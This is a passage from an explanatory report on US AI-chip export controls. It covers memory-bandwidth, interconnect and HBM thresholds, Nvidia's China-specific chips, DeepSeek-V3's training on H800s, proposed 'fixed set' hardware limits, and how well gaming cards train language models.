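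A limit on bandwidth is therefore mainly a limit on inference. Unlike a few years ago, such a limit now also matters for a rule about training, because developers do much of their training on text that the model itself generates. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts many problems and software strengthens whatever led to good answers. In April 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, argued that export controls did not yet account for this change. It pointed out that developers also use inference to produce synthetic training data and to let finished models reason for longer.

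Bandwidth sorts the products well. A limit of 2,000 GB per second would misclassify only one of the nine gaming cards and data center chips, the L20. The Mac and the workstation card would fall below the limit. But the margin is thin, because the A100 has only 14 percent more bandwidth than the RTX 5090. The standard for GDDR7, the memory on the RTX 50 series, allows up to 48 billion bits per second on each wire. At that speed, a gaming card with the RTX 5090's 512 wires would reach 3,072 GB per second, nearly as much as an H100.

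### The H20

The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's TPP but 19 percent more memory bandwidth and 20 percent more memory capacity. The 2023 rule counted neither bandwidth nor capacity. IFP, citing a 2023 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, put the H20 about 20 percent ahead of the H100 at inference, nearly the same as its advantage in bandwidth.

That advantage depends on how many users the chip serves at once. When a chip generates text for many users together, it reads each parameter once and uses it for all of them. The H20 can perform only 37 operations per byte it reads from memory, so its matrix units become the bottleneck at around 37 users. The H100 still has spare computing capacity then, and by this calculation it overtakes the H20 at about 44 users. Long conversations shift the advantage back toward the H20, because the chip has to reread each conversation's stored intermediate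 results for every new token, and users can't share those results.

The choice of metric greatly affects how many H20s a government would consider safe to sell. IFP estimated that three Chinese companies had ordered about 1.33 million H20s for $16 billion. That order was equivalent to about 200,000 H100s by TPP, but nearly 1.6 million by memory bandwidth.

The H20 can also train large models, though doing so takes many more chips. Tencent's published instructions for Hunyuan-Large, a model that took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, mention H20s. IFP took this as evidence that Tencent had trained the model on H20s, although the instructions cover only fine-tuning, a later and smaller stage of training. IFP calculated that the whole training run would have taken four to nine months on 2,700 H20s.

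IFP chose 2,700 because US rules forbid exporting many chips to China for use in a supercomputer. The rules define a supercomputer as a system that reaches 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet. About 2,700 H20s reach that speed, and IFP estimated that they would fit in less than half the space. BIS could therefore stop the sales by informing Nvidia that the H20 needed a license, without changing 3A090.

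On April 9, 2025, the US government began requiring a license to export to China Nvidia's H20 and "any other circuits achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof," Nvidia (2025) told investors. The government's stated concern was that the chips might be used in a supercomputer. Deccan Herald's *US issues export licensing requirements for Nvidia, AMD chips to China* (2025) reported that the Commerce Department had confirmed the requirement for the H20 and AMD's MI308, and that Nvidia expected $5.5 billion in charges. By late July, the administration had signaled that it might allow H20 sales again as part of a trade truce with China, according to Fortune (2025).

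### The RTX 5090D's successor

Nvidia's description of the April restriction contains no numbers. Read literally, it would not affect gaming cards, since the H20 has more than twice the memory bandwidth of an RTX 5090. But press reports that month said Intel had notified its Chinese customers of much lower limits. Under those limits, a chip reportedly needed a license if it had at least 1,400 GB per second of memory bandwidth, 1,100 GB per second of interconnect bandwidth, or 1,700 GB per second of the two combined.

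The RTX 5090D, which Nvidia designed to stay just below the TPP limit, has the same memory bandwidth as the RTX 5090, 1,792 GB per second. That would exceed the memory bandwidth limit by 28 percent and would by itself exceed the combined limit. According to reports that same spring based on Chinese distributors, Nvidia had told its partners to stop supplying the card.

In August 2025 Nvidia introduced the RTX 5090D V2 in China. It has the same number of ordinary arithmetic units and the same advertised AI speed as the RTX 5090D, but 24 GB of memory instead of 32. Removing four of the sixteen memory chips removed a quarter of the data wires, which cut the bandwidth to 384 × 28 ÷ 8 = 1,344 GB per second, 4 percent below the reported limit. The card's connection to the rest of the computer adds about 128 GB per second, bringing the total to about 1,472 GB per second, which is also within the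 combined limit.

The new card's specifications are public, but the explanation for them is inferred. The report of a halt came from distributors, and BIS did not publish the limits as a rule at the time. However, the numbers fit this explanation very well. Press reports in August put the bandwidth of another Nvidia product for China, a server card called the RTX 6000D, at 1,398 GB per second, and two products are unlikely to fall just below the same threshold by coincidence.

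Early reviews in China found the V2 only slightly slower than the original in games. In theory, it should generate text for a single user 25 percent more slowly, and it can hold the training state of 1.5 billion parameters instead of 2 billion. Its matrix units are as fast as before, so a buyer who divided a large training run among many cards would lose much less than 25 percent of the speed on large matrix multiplications. The TPP limit that produced the first RTX 5090D had the opposite effect from the bandwidth limit, because it slowed training and left single-user text generation almost unchanged.

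### The GAIN AI Act

The three bandwidth limits in the reports about Intel's notice soon appeared in the version of the *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (Congressional Record, 2025) that Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren submitted in September 2025 as an amendment to the annual defense bill. It would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and certain other countries. A chip counted as advanced if it reached the minimum TPP and density of either of 3A090's two lower tiers (paragraphs b.1 and b.2) or any one of the three bandwidth limits, so memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB per second was enough on its own.

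The September text did not expressly exempt products not designed or marketed for data centers. The bill would have covered the RTX 5090 for its memory bandwidth, but it would also have covered the RTX 5090, RTX 4090, RTX 5080 and even the RTX 5070 for their TPP and density. The missing exemption therefore did more to bring in gaming cards than the bandwidth limit did. 3DTested's *Nvidia says 'We never deprive American customers'* quotes Nvidia's objection that the bill would restrict competition in every industry that uses "mainstream computing chips."

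Of Nvidia's three data center chips for China, the bandwidth limits would have affected only the H20. The L20's bandwidth is 864 GB per second and the L2's is about 300. 3DTested listed the L2 among the chips the bill would cover, but the L2's TPP is too low.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), an October draft, kept the three bandwidth figures and added the missing exemption for gaming cards. The limits would not have applied to any true gaming card, whatever its memory.

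The Senate passed a defense bill that included the GAIN AI Act, but the House version left it out, according to Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). Microsoft supported the act, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it. In December, lawmakers kept it out of the final bill. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) called this a massive lobbying win for Nvidia.

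The same bandwidth limits reappeared in April 2026 in the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), also introduced by Banks. The bill would require a license for chips above those limits and give Congress at least 30 days to examine each proposed license. It excludes general-purpose processors (CPUs) and products that are not designed or marketed for data centers. The CPU exclusion is useful because server CPUs are approaching these limits too. AMD has announced a memory bandwidth of 1,600 GB per second for its 2026 generation, code-named Venice.

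The bill would ban exports to China of a smaller group of restricted chips. It defines this group by TPP, performance density and the date a chip went on sale, and sets no bandwidth limit. A new chip with the H20's TPP and density would therefore need a license but would not be banned, however fast its memory was. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Brian Mast offered in June, defines both groups the same way.

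This time the proposal has gone further. The Senate version of the next defense bill included the AI OVERWATCH Act in July, according to *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). In November, *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (Reuters, 2026) identified three chip measures that could be included in the final bill. On December 4, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to attach the measures. Congress was still preparing to release the negotiated text, so the bandwidth figures could still change.

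### The January 2026 rule

The GAIN and OVERWATCH limits would bring more chips under control, while BIS's January 2026 rule uses bandwidth to determine which already controlled chips can receive easier treatment. Under that rule, case-by-case review for China requires a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second.

Both chips named in the rule fall within its limits. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* lists bandwidths of 4,800 GB per second for the H200 and 6,000 for AMD's MI325X. The B300 is the only chip in the table above the limit of 6,500, and its TPP is also far too high, so the bandwidth limit doesn't change which of these chips qualify. It would matter if Nvidia took the same approach as with the H20 and sold a B300 with less processing power and the same memory. Such a chip could have a TPP of 20,000, but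 its bandwidth of 8,000 GB per second would disqualify it.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the rule's total DRAM bandwidth includes all bandwidth between a chip and its DRAM, whether the memory is in the same package, as HBM is, or outside it, as GDDR usually is. If the chip reaches some memory through its links to other hardware, the maker can count that bandwidth as interconnect instead, but must count it as one or the other. A maker can't lower a chip's score by switching to another type of DRAM or moving the memory farther away.

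A chip could still use memory that is not DRAM. Cerebras makes a processor the size of a whole wafer with 44 GB of SRAM, a faster type of memory, built into the silicon. Cerebras quotes an internal bandwidth of 21 million GB per second, none of which counts as DRAM bandwidth. That processor is still controlled because it is far above the TPP limit, but a smaller chip of the same kind could generate text very quickly with a DRAM bandwidth of zero.

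The rule has had limited practical effect, for reasons unrelated to the metric. The Chinese government reportedly told companies it would not approve H200 imports, except for users such as research institutions (Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy*). Faisal reports that Nvidia had stopped selling the licensed chips by December.

### High-bandwidth memory as the test

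A simpler rule would depend only on whether a chip has HBM. Each HBM stack connects through at least 1,024 wires, compared with 32 for a typical GDDR chip, and has to sit right next to the processor. An inspector can therefore recognize HBM by looking at the package, without knowing the chip's speed.

The test would match BIS's existing control on HBM sold separately, which Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) lists among recent additions to US rules. For several months, a Chinese company could buy HBM inside an H20 without a license under 3A090, but not the same memory on its own. This difference made some sense because a buyer can't easily remove the stacks and attach them to a Chinese processor.

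IFP proposed two ways to close the gap. BIS could control any data center chip packaged with the kinds of HBM that already need a license when exported on their own, or it could add memory bandwidth to the chip thresholds. The HBM rule would be simpler because it could reuse existing definitions. A bandwidth threshold would be easier to adjust.

Of the nine gaming cards and data center chips, the HBM test misclassifies only the L20. It excludes every current gaming card, but it would have captured several that AMD made with HBM between 2015 and 2019. One of these, the Radeon VII, has a bandwidth of 1,024 GB per second, slightly more than the RTX 4090's. Gaming cards seem unlikely to use HBM again while AI companies are willing to pay so much for it.

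The AI products that the test misses are a more serious problem. Besides the L20, they include the server edition of the RTX PRO 6000, which has 96 GB of GDDR and half the H100's TPP. In September 2025 Nvidia also announced the Rubin CPX, a data center chip with 128 GB of GDDR7. It is meant to process long prompts, a part of inference that, like training, involves handling many tokens at once and doing a lot of arithmetic for each byte read.

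A company could take the same approach to sell training chips under an HBM rule, for example by combining the H100's arithmetic throughput with the RTX 5090's memory. The chip would have to perform about 550 operations per byte to keep its matrix units busy, and the large matrix multiplications in training perform more than twice that many. It would generate text slowly, and training steps limited by memory bandwidth would take longer, but it would still train models far faster than an H20. An HBM rule would not cover the chip, although its TPP would be far above the existing limit of 4,800.

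## Interconnect speed

A limit on interconnect bandwidth, the speed of a chip's links to other chips, can have almost no effect on gamers, because a game runs on a single card. But Nvidia found this limit the easiest to design around, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed it from 3A090 after a year.

### Three ways to divide the work

Chips training the same model can't work independently for long, because each parameter update normally depends on examples spread across all of them. Developers divide the work in three main ways and often combine them.

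If the chips split the training data, each has a copy of the model and processes different examples. Each chip calculates its own gradients, and the chips then average them so that every copy receives the same adjustment. This exchange happens once per round of adjustments, called a step.

When a model is split by layers, each chip holds a few consecutive layers and passes its results to the chip with the next ones. The gradients later travel back along the same chain. This method moves little data between chips, but chips sit idle unless several batches of examples are moving through the chain at once.

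If developers split a model's individual matrices across chips, each chip calculates part of every layer's output. The chips have to combine those parts several times per layer, and none can continue until each exchange finishes. This method moves more data than other ways of splitting a model, and the chips can't easily do other work during the exchanges.

### Averaging the gradients of a 7-billion-parameter model

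Suppose a developer splits the data among 256 H100s and processes about 4 million tokens per step. If the chips reach 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, the arithmetic takes about 1.7 seconds. The chips then average their gradients.

1. At 2 bytes per parameter, each chip has 14 GB of gradients.
2. The software arranges the chips in a ring and divides the gradients into 256 pieces. Each chip sends a piece to its neighbor, which adds its own values and passes the sum on. After 255 passes, every chip has the complete total for one piece.
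3. The chips circulate the finished pieces in another 255 passes, until each chip has all of them.
4. Each round moves almost 14 GB out of every chip, so a chip sends about 28 GB per step and receives the same amount.

The total barely depends on the number of chips. With eight chips, each would send 24.5 GB.

An H100 can't hold the model's full training state of 112 GB, so developers usually have each chip store the master copy and running averages for only its share of the parameters. The second round then distributes updated parameters instead of averaged gradients, but the traffic is still 28 GB.

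| Connection | Speed in each direction (GB per second) | Time to send 28 GB |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink on an H100 | 450 | 0.06 seconds |
| PCIe 5 slot | about 64 | 0.44 seconds |
| 400-gigabit network card | 50 | 0.56 seconds |
| 1 GB/s link | 1 | 28 seconds |
| Home connection (100 megabits per second) | 0.0125 | 37 minutes |

NVLink is Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs, and PCIe is the standard slot that connects a graphics card to the rest of a computer. Del Sozzo and colleagues list both among the ways Nvidia's GPUs communicate with one another.

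A chip can start sending the gradients of some layers while it is still calculating others. In this example, most of the 0.44 seconds of communication through a PCIe 5 slot could overlap with the 1.7 seconds of arithmetic. At 1 GB/s, even with this overlap, each step takes at least 16 times as long as the arithmetic alone. Training on 2 trillion tokens takes about 480,000 steps. The arithmetic would take 10 days, but the communication would take five months at 1 GB/s and 34 years over the home connection, unless the developer used a method that exchanges data less often.

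The bandwidth a run needs also depends on how the developer divides the work among chips. Suppose the same 256 chips work in groups of eight, with each matrix split across a group. A typical model of this size has 32 layers, represents each token as 4,096 numbers and needs four exchanges per layer. Each chip then sends about 240 GB per step within its group, which takes half a second over NVLink but almost four seconds over PCIe 5. If each group splits the layers among its chips instead, each chip passes on only about 2 GB, so a developer with slow links can reduce this traffic by a factor of about 100.

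### Gaming cards and the test chips

A gaming card sends out little data during play. Finished images for a 4K monitor at 240 frames per second take about 6 GB per second, and they go to the monitor rather than to another chip. The card receives instructions and game data through its PCIe slot, but most of what it needs is already in its own memory. In tests of the RTX 5090, cutting the slot's speed to a quarter reduced frame rates by only a few percent.

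Some gamers used to install two graphics cards and split the rendering between them, so Nvidia put NVLink on a few expensive gaming cards. The RTX 3090, released in 2020, had an NVLink connection of about 113 GB per second. Few new games supported two cards by then, and Nvidia left NVLink off the RTX 40 and RTX 50 series.

The table adds up both directions, as makers usually do for NVLink, and includes the PCIe slot.

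| Product | NVLink (GB per second) | Total with slot or ports (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|
| B300 | 1,800 | about 2,050 |
| H100 and H200 | 900 | about 1,030 |
| H20 | 900 | about 1,030 |
| A100 | 600 | about 660 |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | None | about 128 |
| RTX 5090 | None | about 128 |
| RTX 5080 | None | about 128 |
| Mac Studio (M3 Ultra) | None | about 120 |
| RTX 4090 | None | about 64 |
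| L20 | None | about 64 |

An interconnect limit of 600 GB per second misclassifies only one of the nine gaming cards and data center chips, the L20. The best limit on memory bandwidth also misclassifies only the L20, but it separates the other chips by a much smaller margin. The A100 has only 14 percent more memory bandwidth than the RTX 5090 but about five times the interconnect bandwidth. The higher limit in the GAIN AI Act, 1,100 GB per second, would have covered only the B300 of the nine.

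The gap should also last for some time. Each new version of PCIe doubles the speed of the slot, so a gaming card with PCIe 7 would reach about 512 GB per second, still below the threshold of 600. A bigger problem is the number of AI products that also fall below that threshold. The server edition of the RTX PRO 6000, for example, has no NVLink either, and it has half the total processing performance (TPP) of an H100.

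### The 600 GB/s threshold

The Bureau of Industry and Security's October 2022 version of 3A090 covered a chip only if it reached both a TPP of 4,800 and an "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate" of 600 GB per second "over all inputs and outputs."

"Bidirectional" speed was the sum of the speeds in both directions, so under the rule an H100 counted as 900 GB per second rather than 450. "All inputs and outputs" included the PCIe slot as well as NVLink. The rule excluded connections to volatile memory, which includes HBM and GDDR. Otherwise, the RTX 4090's memory bandwidth of 1,008 GB per second would have put it over the limit.

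BIS probably chose both thresholds with the A100 in mind. That chip has exactly 600 GB per second of NVLink bandwidth, and its TPP of 4,992 is 4 percent above the TPP threshold.

The same rule had a lower tier with a limit of 150 GB per second. According to Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls*, a chip fell into that tier if it reached either this limit or a processing speed of 8 trillion operations per second. Even cheap gaming cards exceeded that processing speed, so they fell into the tier despite their slow links. The consequences were much milder, however, because the tier mainly restricted exports to a few countries such as Iran and North Korea.

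A commenter asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to explain how to calculate the transfer rate. BIS wrote in its 2023 reply that it was retaining the parameter, but the revised 3A090 in the same document does not contain it.

### The A800 and H800

The 2022 rule applied only to chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by changing just one, and it had a strong reason to do so. *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans* (Hetzner, 2023) reports that the restrictions put at risk $400 million in quarterly sales the company had expected from China. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and later the H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links.

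The A800's chip-to-chip rate was 400 GB per second, down from 600 on the A100, according to The Express Tribune. Nvidia told reporters that nobody could program the chip to exceed the limit. The rule also covered chips "programmable to have" the higher rate, so a limit that customers could reverse in software would not have been enough.

Like the A800, the H800 had an interconnect speed of 400 GB per second, compared with 900 on the H100. Each NVLink connection on these chips carries 50 GB per second, so 400 GB per second corresponds to eight working connections, compared with 12 on the A100 and 18 on the H100. The H800's matrix units were as fast as the H100's, and its TPP of 15,832 was more than three times the threshold, but the 2022 rule didn't cover it because its interconnect was too slow.

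For the 7-billion-parameter model, sending the gradients would take 0.14 seconds on the H800 and 0.06 on the H100. Both times are short compared with the 1.7 seconds of arithmetic. The H800 would lose more time if the developer split the matrices, since those exchanges would take about 1.2 seconds, compared with 0.5 on the H100. To comply by reducing TPP, Nvidia would have had to cut the H100's arithmetic speed by 70 percent, which would have slowed training however the developer divided the work.

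### DeepSeek-V3

The best evidence that the slower links did little to limit AI training comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained a leading model on 2,048 H800s. The model has 671 billion parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) puts the training at 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days for the whole cluster, not including the company's earlier experiments.

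Each of DeepSeek's servers held eight H800s connected by NVLink. Eight 400-gigabit network cards carried traffic between servers, giving each chip 50 GB/s in each direction, the same as in Nvidia's standard H100 server. The 600 GB/s rule therefore slowed the links inside DeepSeek's servers but not the network connecting them.

The model is a "mixture of experts," in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. About 37 billion of the parameters are active for each token. According to Zhao and colleagues, training takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for a conventional model with 405 billion parameters. However, the design requires more communication, because the experts are on different chips and the data for each token has to travel to its experts and back in almost every layer.

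DeepSeek's engineers adapted the training to these links in several ways.

- They avoided splitting individual matrices across chips during training, because this method depends most on NVLink.
- They grouped the experts by server and let each token use experts on at most four servers. The data crosses the network once for each server, and NVLink then takes it to the right chips.
- They sent data to the experts as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit, which halved the traffic in that direction.
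- They wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe, which feeds batches into the chain of layers from both ends. While a chip calculates with one batch, it exchanges data for another.

DualPipe took up processing capacity and memory. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, DeepSeek reserved some of each chip's processor blocks for communication, so that exchanges between experts caused almost no delay to the arithmetic. DeepSeek's technical report gives the number as 20 of 132 blocks, or 15 percent. The method also stores two copies of the parameters, although researchers later found a way to avoid this.

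Based on the published figures, each H800 averaged about 370 trillion useful operations per second, or 37 percent of its peak 16-bit speed. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent when it trained a 405-billion-parameter model on H100s with full-speed links. This comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, because its chips did much of their work in 8 bits, where their peak speed is twice as high. Even so, the slower links did not prevent efficient training at this scale.

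Export restrictions may have delayed DeepSeek. IFP's *The H20 Problem* argues that H800s were still weaker than the chips Nvidia sold in the United States, and that Chinese companies would probably have built powerful models much sooner with full access. It quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying money had never been the company's problem. DeepSeek also had to spend skilled engineers' time working around restrictions that its American competitors did not face. But a company only has to solve such problems once, and DeepSeek published many of its solutions.

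Slow links can be more of a handicap when a finished model answers users. Zhao and colleagues calculated the theoretical maximum speed of a system in which each chip holds one expert and processes 32 tokens at a time. With 50 GB per second between chips, the two exchanges in each layer take about 121 microseconds, and the model can generate at most 67 tokens per second for each user. At 900 GB per second in each direction, as in Nvidia's systems of 72 linked GPUs, the exchanges take less than 7 microseconds and the maximum is about 1,200 tokens per second. Real systems would be slower, and the researchers had not tested the higher figure.

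### Why BIS dropped the limit

BIS removed the interconnect limit in October 2023, so the A800, H800 and RTX 4090 became controlled based on their TPP alone. The change came too late to affect DeepSeek's V3 model. According to South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek paper offers new details*, DeepSeek and the hedge fund that owns it had already stockpiled H800s.

BIS could have kept the two-part rule and lowered the threshold, but a slightly lower threshold would have had little effect. At 300 GB per second, Nvidia could have sold an H800 with less NVLink bandwidth. At 150 GB per second, it could have sold one with only a PCIe 5 connection, which is still fast enough to average gradients in less than half a second. A limit low enough to make ordinary training impractical would have to be below the PCIe speed of every current gaming card.

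### The fixed set

In the same 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comments on using interconnect speed to exempt powerful chips that could not join a large cluster, rather than to control chips with fast links. In its example, a product would contain up to 256 AI chips along with general-purpose processors and network cards. The chips could exchange data at full speed within the product, but the product could communicate with the outside at no more than 1 GB per second in at least one direction.

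Slowing a chip's interconnect in one direction is enough to hinder training across many chips, because averaging gradients requires the group to send as much data as it receives. A product with fast input and slow output could load training data quickly but could not share its gradients as quickly. It could still serve a finished model to many people, because text takes up little bandwidth. At about 4 bytes per token, 1 GB per second carries 250 million tokens per second.

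BIS suggested that each device could prove its identity to the others with a cryptographic signature, using a secret key in tamperproof circuitry. A chip would then refuse fast connections to devices outside its set. The agency asked for designs that would be hard to circumvent and for estimates of their cost, time to market and likely demand.

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organization RAND analyzed the idea in early 2024 and called it the "fixed set." They considered it alongside offline licensing, in which a chip stops working unless its owner regularly obtains a new license. A fixed set restricts only how many chips can work together, so the owner would not need ongoing permission to use them.

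Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s. An exempt set of 256 H800s would have enough memory for the model's training state and could complete the training in about 15 months. B300s are about 2.5 times as fast at 16 bits, so 256 of them might take six months. A regulator would have to reduce the size of the exempt set as chips improved, or it would soon be able to train the models that the rule was supposed to prevent.

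Joining several sets would be much harder. Suppose a company had eight sets of 256 H800s, as many chips in total as DeepSeek used, and each set kept a full copy of V3. Averaging the gradients at each step would move about 2,350 GB out of each set, which would take 39 minutes at 1 GB per second. DeepSeek's cluster needed about 21 seconds per step, so the run would take more than 100 times as long.

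*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also aims for a slowdown of that size, and adapts the fixed set for a treaty. It calls the groups "pods" and puts the limit in the networking equipment instead of the chips. A physical switch would set the connection to either the normal 400 gigabits per second or about 1 megabit per second, and an inspector could see which was in use. At 4 bytes per token, the slow connection could still carry about 31,000 tokens per second. If the pods were small enough, the limit would also prevent them from running very large models.

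*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), with Kulp among its lead authors, compares predefined pods with a more flexible version, in which regulators could set an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips or on the total bandwidth between them. Customers could then rearrange their hardware, and regulators could tighten the cap as chips improved. But someone would need the power to change the cap on chips already in use, and an attacker could try to exploit the mechanism for changing it.

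*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) predicts only modest near-term benefits. A limit built into a facility instead of its chips could be in place sooner, but inspectors would have to make sure nobody rewired the cluster after they left. The paper suggests in-person audits, cameras, cable inspections, tamper-resistant enclosures and logs of which chips communicated with each other. An export rule can't rely on most of these once the hardware is in China, so it would need protection built into the chips.

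The same paper warns that the benefits may shrink rapidly as distributed training improves. For example, if each of the eight sets could work alone for 100 steps between exchanges, it would spend 35 minutes computing for every 39 minutes of communication, and the run would take only about twice as long as DeepSeek's. A regulator could respond by lowering the limit from 1 GB per second, since serving text to users needs much less bandwidth.

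Chipmakers would also need a reason to build such products. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) proposes exempting exported chips from new restrictions if they have certain security features, and rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists fixed sets as a possible condition for export. BIS does not appear to have adopted CNAS's exemption in any later rule.

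For gaming hardware, the natural fixed set is a single computer with one card. The 1 GB/s limit wouldn't slow players down, because even a fast home connection of one gigabit per second is only an eighth of that. But the limit would be hard to enforce, because a gaming card reaches other computers through a motherboard and network card that Nvidia doesn't make. Nvidia would have to tie each card to approved parts, and players would need a way to unlock the card whenever they sold it or replaced the motherboard. A sealed computer such as a game console would be much easier to exempt this way than a card sold on its own.

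## How well consumer cards train large models

Consumer cards train small language models efficiently. In recent runs, a top gaming card did roughly half as much useful work per second as an H100. However, no leading model is known to have been trained on gaming cards. Exempting these cards does little to weaken controls if a government wants to limit only the largest training runs, but it weakens them more if the government also wants to limit smaller models, fine-tuning and inference.

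### Up to four cards in one computer

*LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) compares four RTX 4090s with four L40Ss, which are data center cards built on the same die design. Its software does most of the matrix work in 8 bits. To fit large models into 24 GB per card, it keeps much of the training state in the computer's main memory and recalculates some intermediate results instead of storing them. The table shows tokens processed per second, with the share of theoretical peak speed in parentheses.

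| Model size (parameters) | Four RTX 4090s | Four L40Ss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 181,000 (55%) | 191,000 (27%) |
| 3 billion | 38,000 (61%) | 45,000 (32%) |
| 7 billion | 16,500 (58%) | 21,000 (34%) |
| 14 billion | 7,800 (54%) | 10,000 (31%) |
| 32 billion | 3,400 (51%) | 4,200 (29%) |

On paper, the L40S is about twice as fast for this work because gaming cards are limited to half speed. In practice, the gaming cards reached 78 to 95 percent of the L40Ss' speed, apparently because the L40Ss slowed down when they got too hot or hit their power limit. The result does not apply to the H100, which has much faster memory and links.

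Four RTX 4090 gaming cards trained the 7-billion-parameter model 3.8 times as fast as one did, despite the slow connection between them. This speedup depended on software written for the purpose. With Nvidia's standard communication library, the four RTX 4090s processed only 4,300 tokens per second on the 14-billion-parameter model instead of 7,800, while the L40Ss' speed barely changed.

A model can fit on the cards and still take too long to train. At 20 training tokens per parameter, the four RTX 4090s would need about 98 days for the 7-billion-parameter model and six years for the 32-billion-parameter one.

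Cheaper cards can also train large models, but more slowly. The RTX 5060 Ti, a mid-range card with 16 GB of memory, trained a 7-billion-parameter model at 1,400 tokens per second. *MegaTrain* (2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model on a single RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020. The card reached 30 trillion operations per second, about 21 percent of its peak. An A100 running the same software on a model half that size reached 128 trillion, or 41 percent of its peak.

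### A cluster of RTX 5090s

The best evidence on larger groups of gaming cards comes from China. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 2-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens, first with 24 RTX 5090s and then with 96. The researchers, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, write that policy and cost put data center chips such as the GB200 out of their reach. The run took 17.6 days of computing. The model did better overall than Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen2-1.5B and came close to that model's successor.

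With 24 cards, each card averaged 238 trillion useful operations per second. That was 73 percent of the achievable peak of about 327 trillion for this mix of 8-bit and 16-bit work with 32-bit totals. With 96 cards, the average fell to 192 trillion, or 59 percent, because the cards spent a larger share of each step exchanging gradients. The team had already avoided splitting individual matrices across cards and had connected its eight-card servers with a 400-gigabit network.

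For comparison, DeepSeek's H800s averaged about 370 trillion useful operations per second and Meta's H100s about 375 to 425 trillion. This puts the RTX 5090 at roughly half the speed of an H100, although the comparison isn't matched because DeepSeek and Meta were training far larger models on thousands of chips. The H100's total processing performance (TPP) is 2.4 times the RTX 5090's, so TPP did not overstate the gaming card's usefulness at this small scale.

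Luo and colleagues put the cost of the run at $6,900, excluding failed attempts, smaller experiments, data preparation and salaries. They also calculate that an RTX 5090 delivers about 2.7 times as much arithmetic per dollar as an H200, but the two prices are not comparable. The RTX 5090's $0.31 per hour is the cost of owning and powering the card, spread over five years. The H200's $4.00 per hour is a commercial rental price, which includes the rental company's profit.

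The gaming card's cost advantage would disappear if an owner could run an H200 for about $1.47 per hour, or $64,000 over five years. An American buyer would probably pay less than that for the chip, its share of a server and its electricity. In China, where the H200 is hard to get legally, the gaming card may be the cheaper choice.

### The IAPS stockpiling study

IAPS asked what Chinese buyers could achieve if they tried to collect as many high-end gaming cards as possible. It simulated the purchases through 2035, and estimated how much speed the cards would lose in large training runs by reviewing the literature and interviewing experts in distributed computing. The study has three scenarios:

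- In the baseline, buyers import cards legally and try not to provoke stricter controls.
- With massive investment, they spend far more and keep broad access to the market. IAPS considers this implausible, since BIS would probably respond, and treats it as an upper bound.
- With improved enforcement, legal imports are harder and buyers must partly rely on smuggling.

A well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years, and better policy and enforcement could cut the total to roughly a third. IAPS estimated that gaming cards were three to six times cheaper per unit of theoretical performance. But it expected data center chips to train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and about five times as fast in 2035, because data center chips were improving more quickly.

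The RTX 4090's price advantage over the H100 depends on which theoretical speeds are compared. Schultheis and Alistarh list an H100 at $30,000 and an RTX 4090 gaming card at $2,000. When the chips add up results in 32-bit precision, the H100 is six times as fast, so the RTX 4090 offers 2.5 times as much speed per dollar. With 16-bit sums, which are less suitable for training, the RTX 4090 offers five times as much.

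IAPS concluded that the stockpile would be enough to quickly replicate GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Later measurements make this look plausible. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At the 192 trillion operations per second per card that Luo and colleagues measured, about 12,000 RTX 5090s could do this in 100 days. A larger model would need more communication between cards, but even at a third of that speed, about 36,000 cards would be enough.

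The study also predicted that within five years the stockpile could supply as much computing power as IAPS expected OpenAI to use for GPT-5, a model that did not exist yet. Replicating GPT-4 has also become easier, because developers need less computing power for the same result. DeepSeek-V3, released less than two years after GPT-4, took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train, less than a fifth as many as GPT-4.

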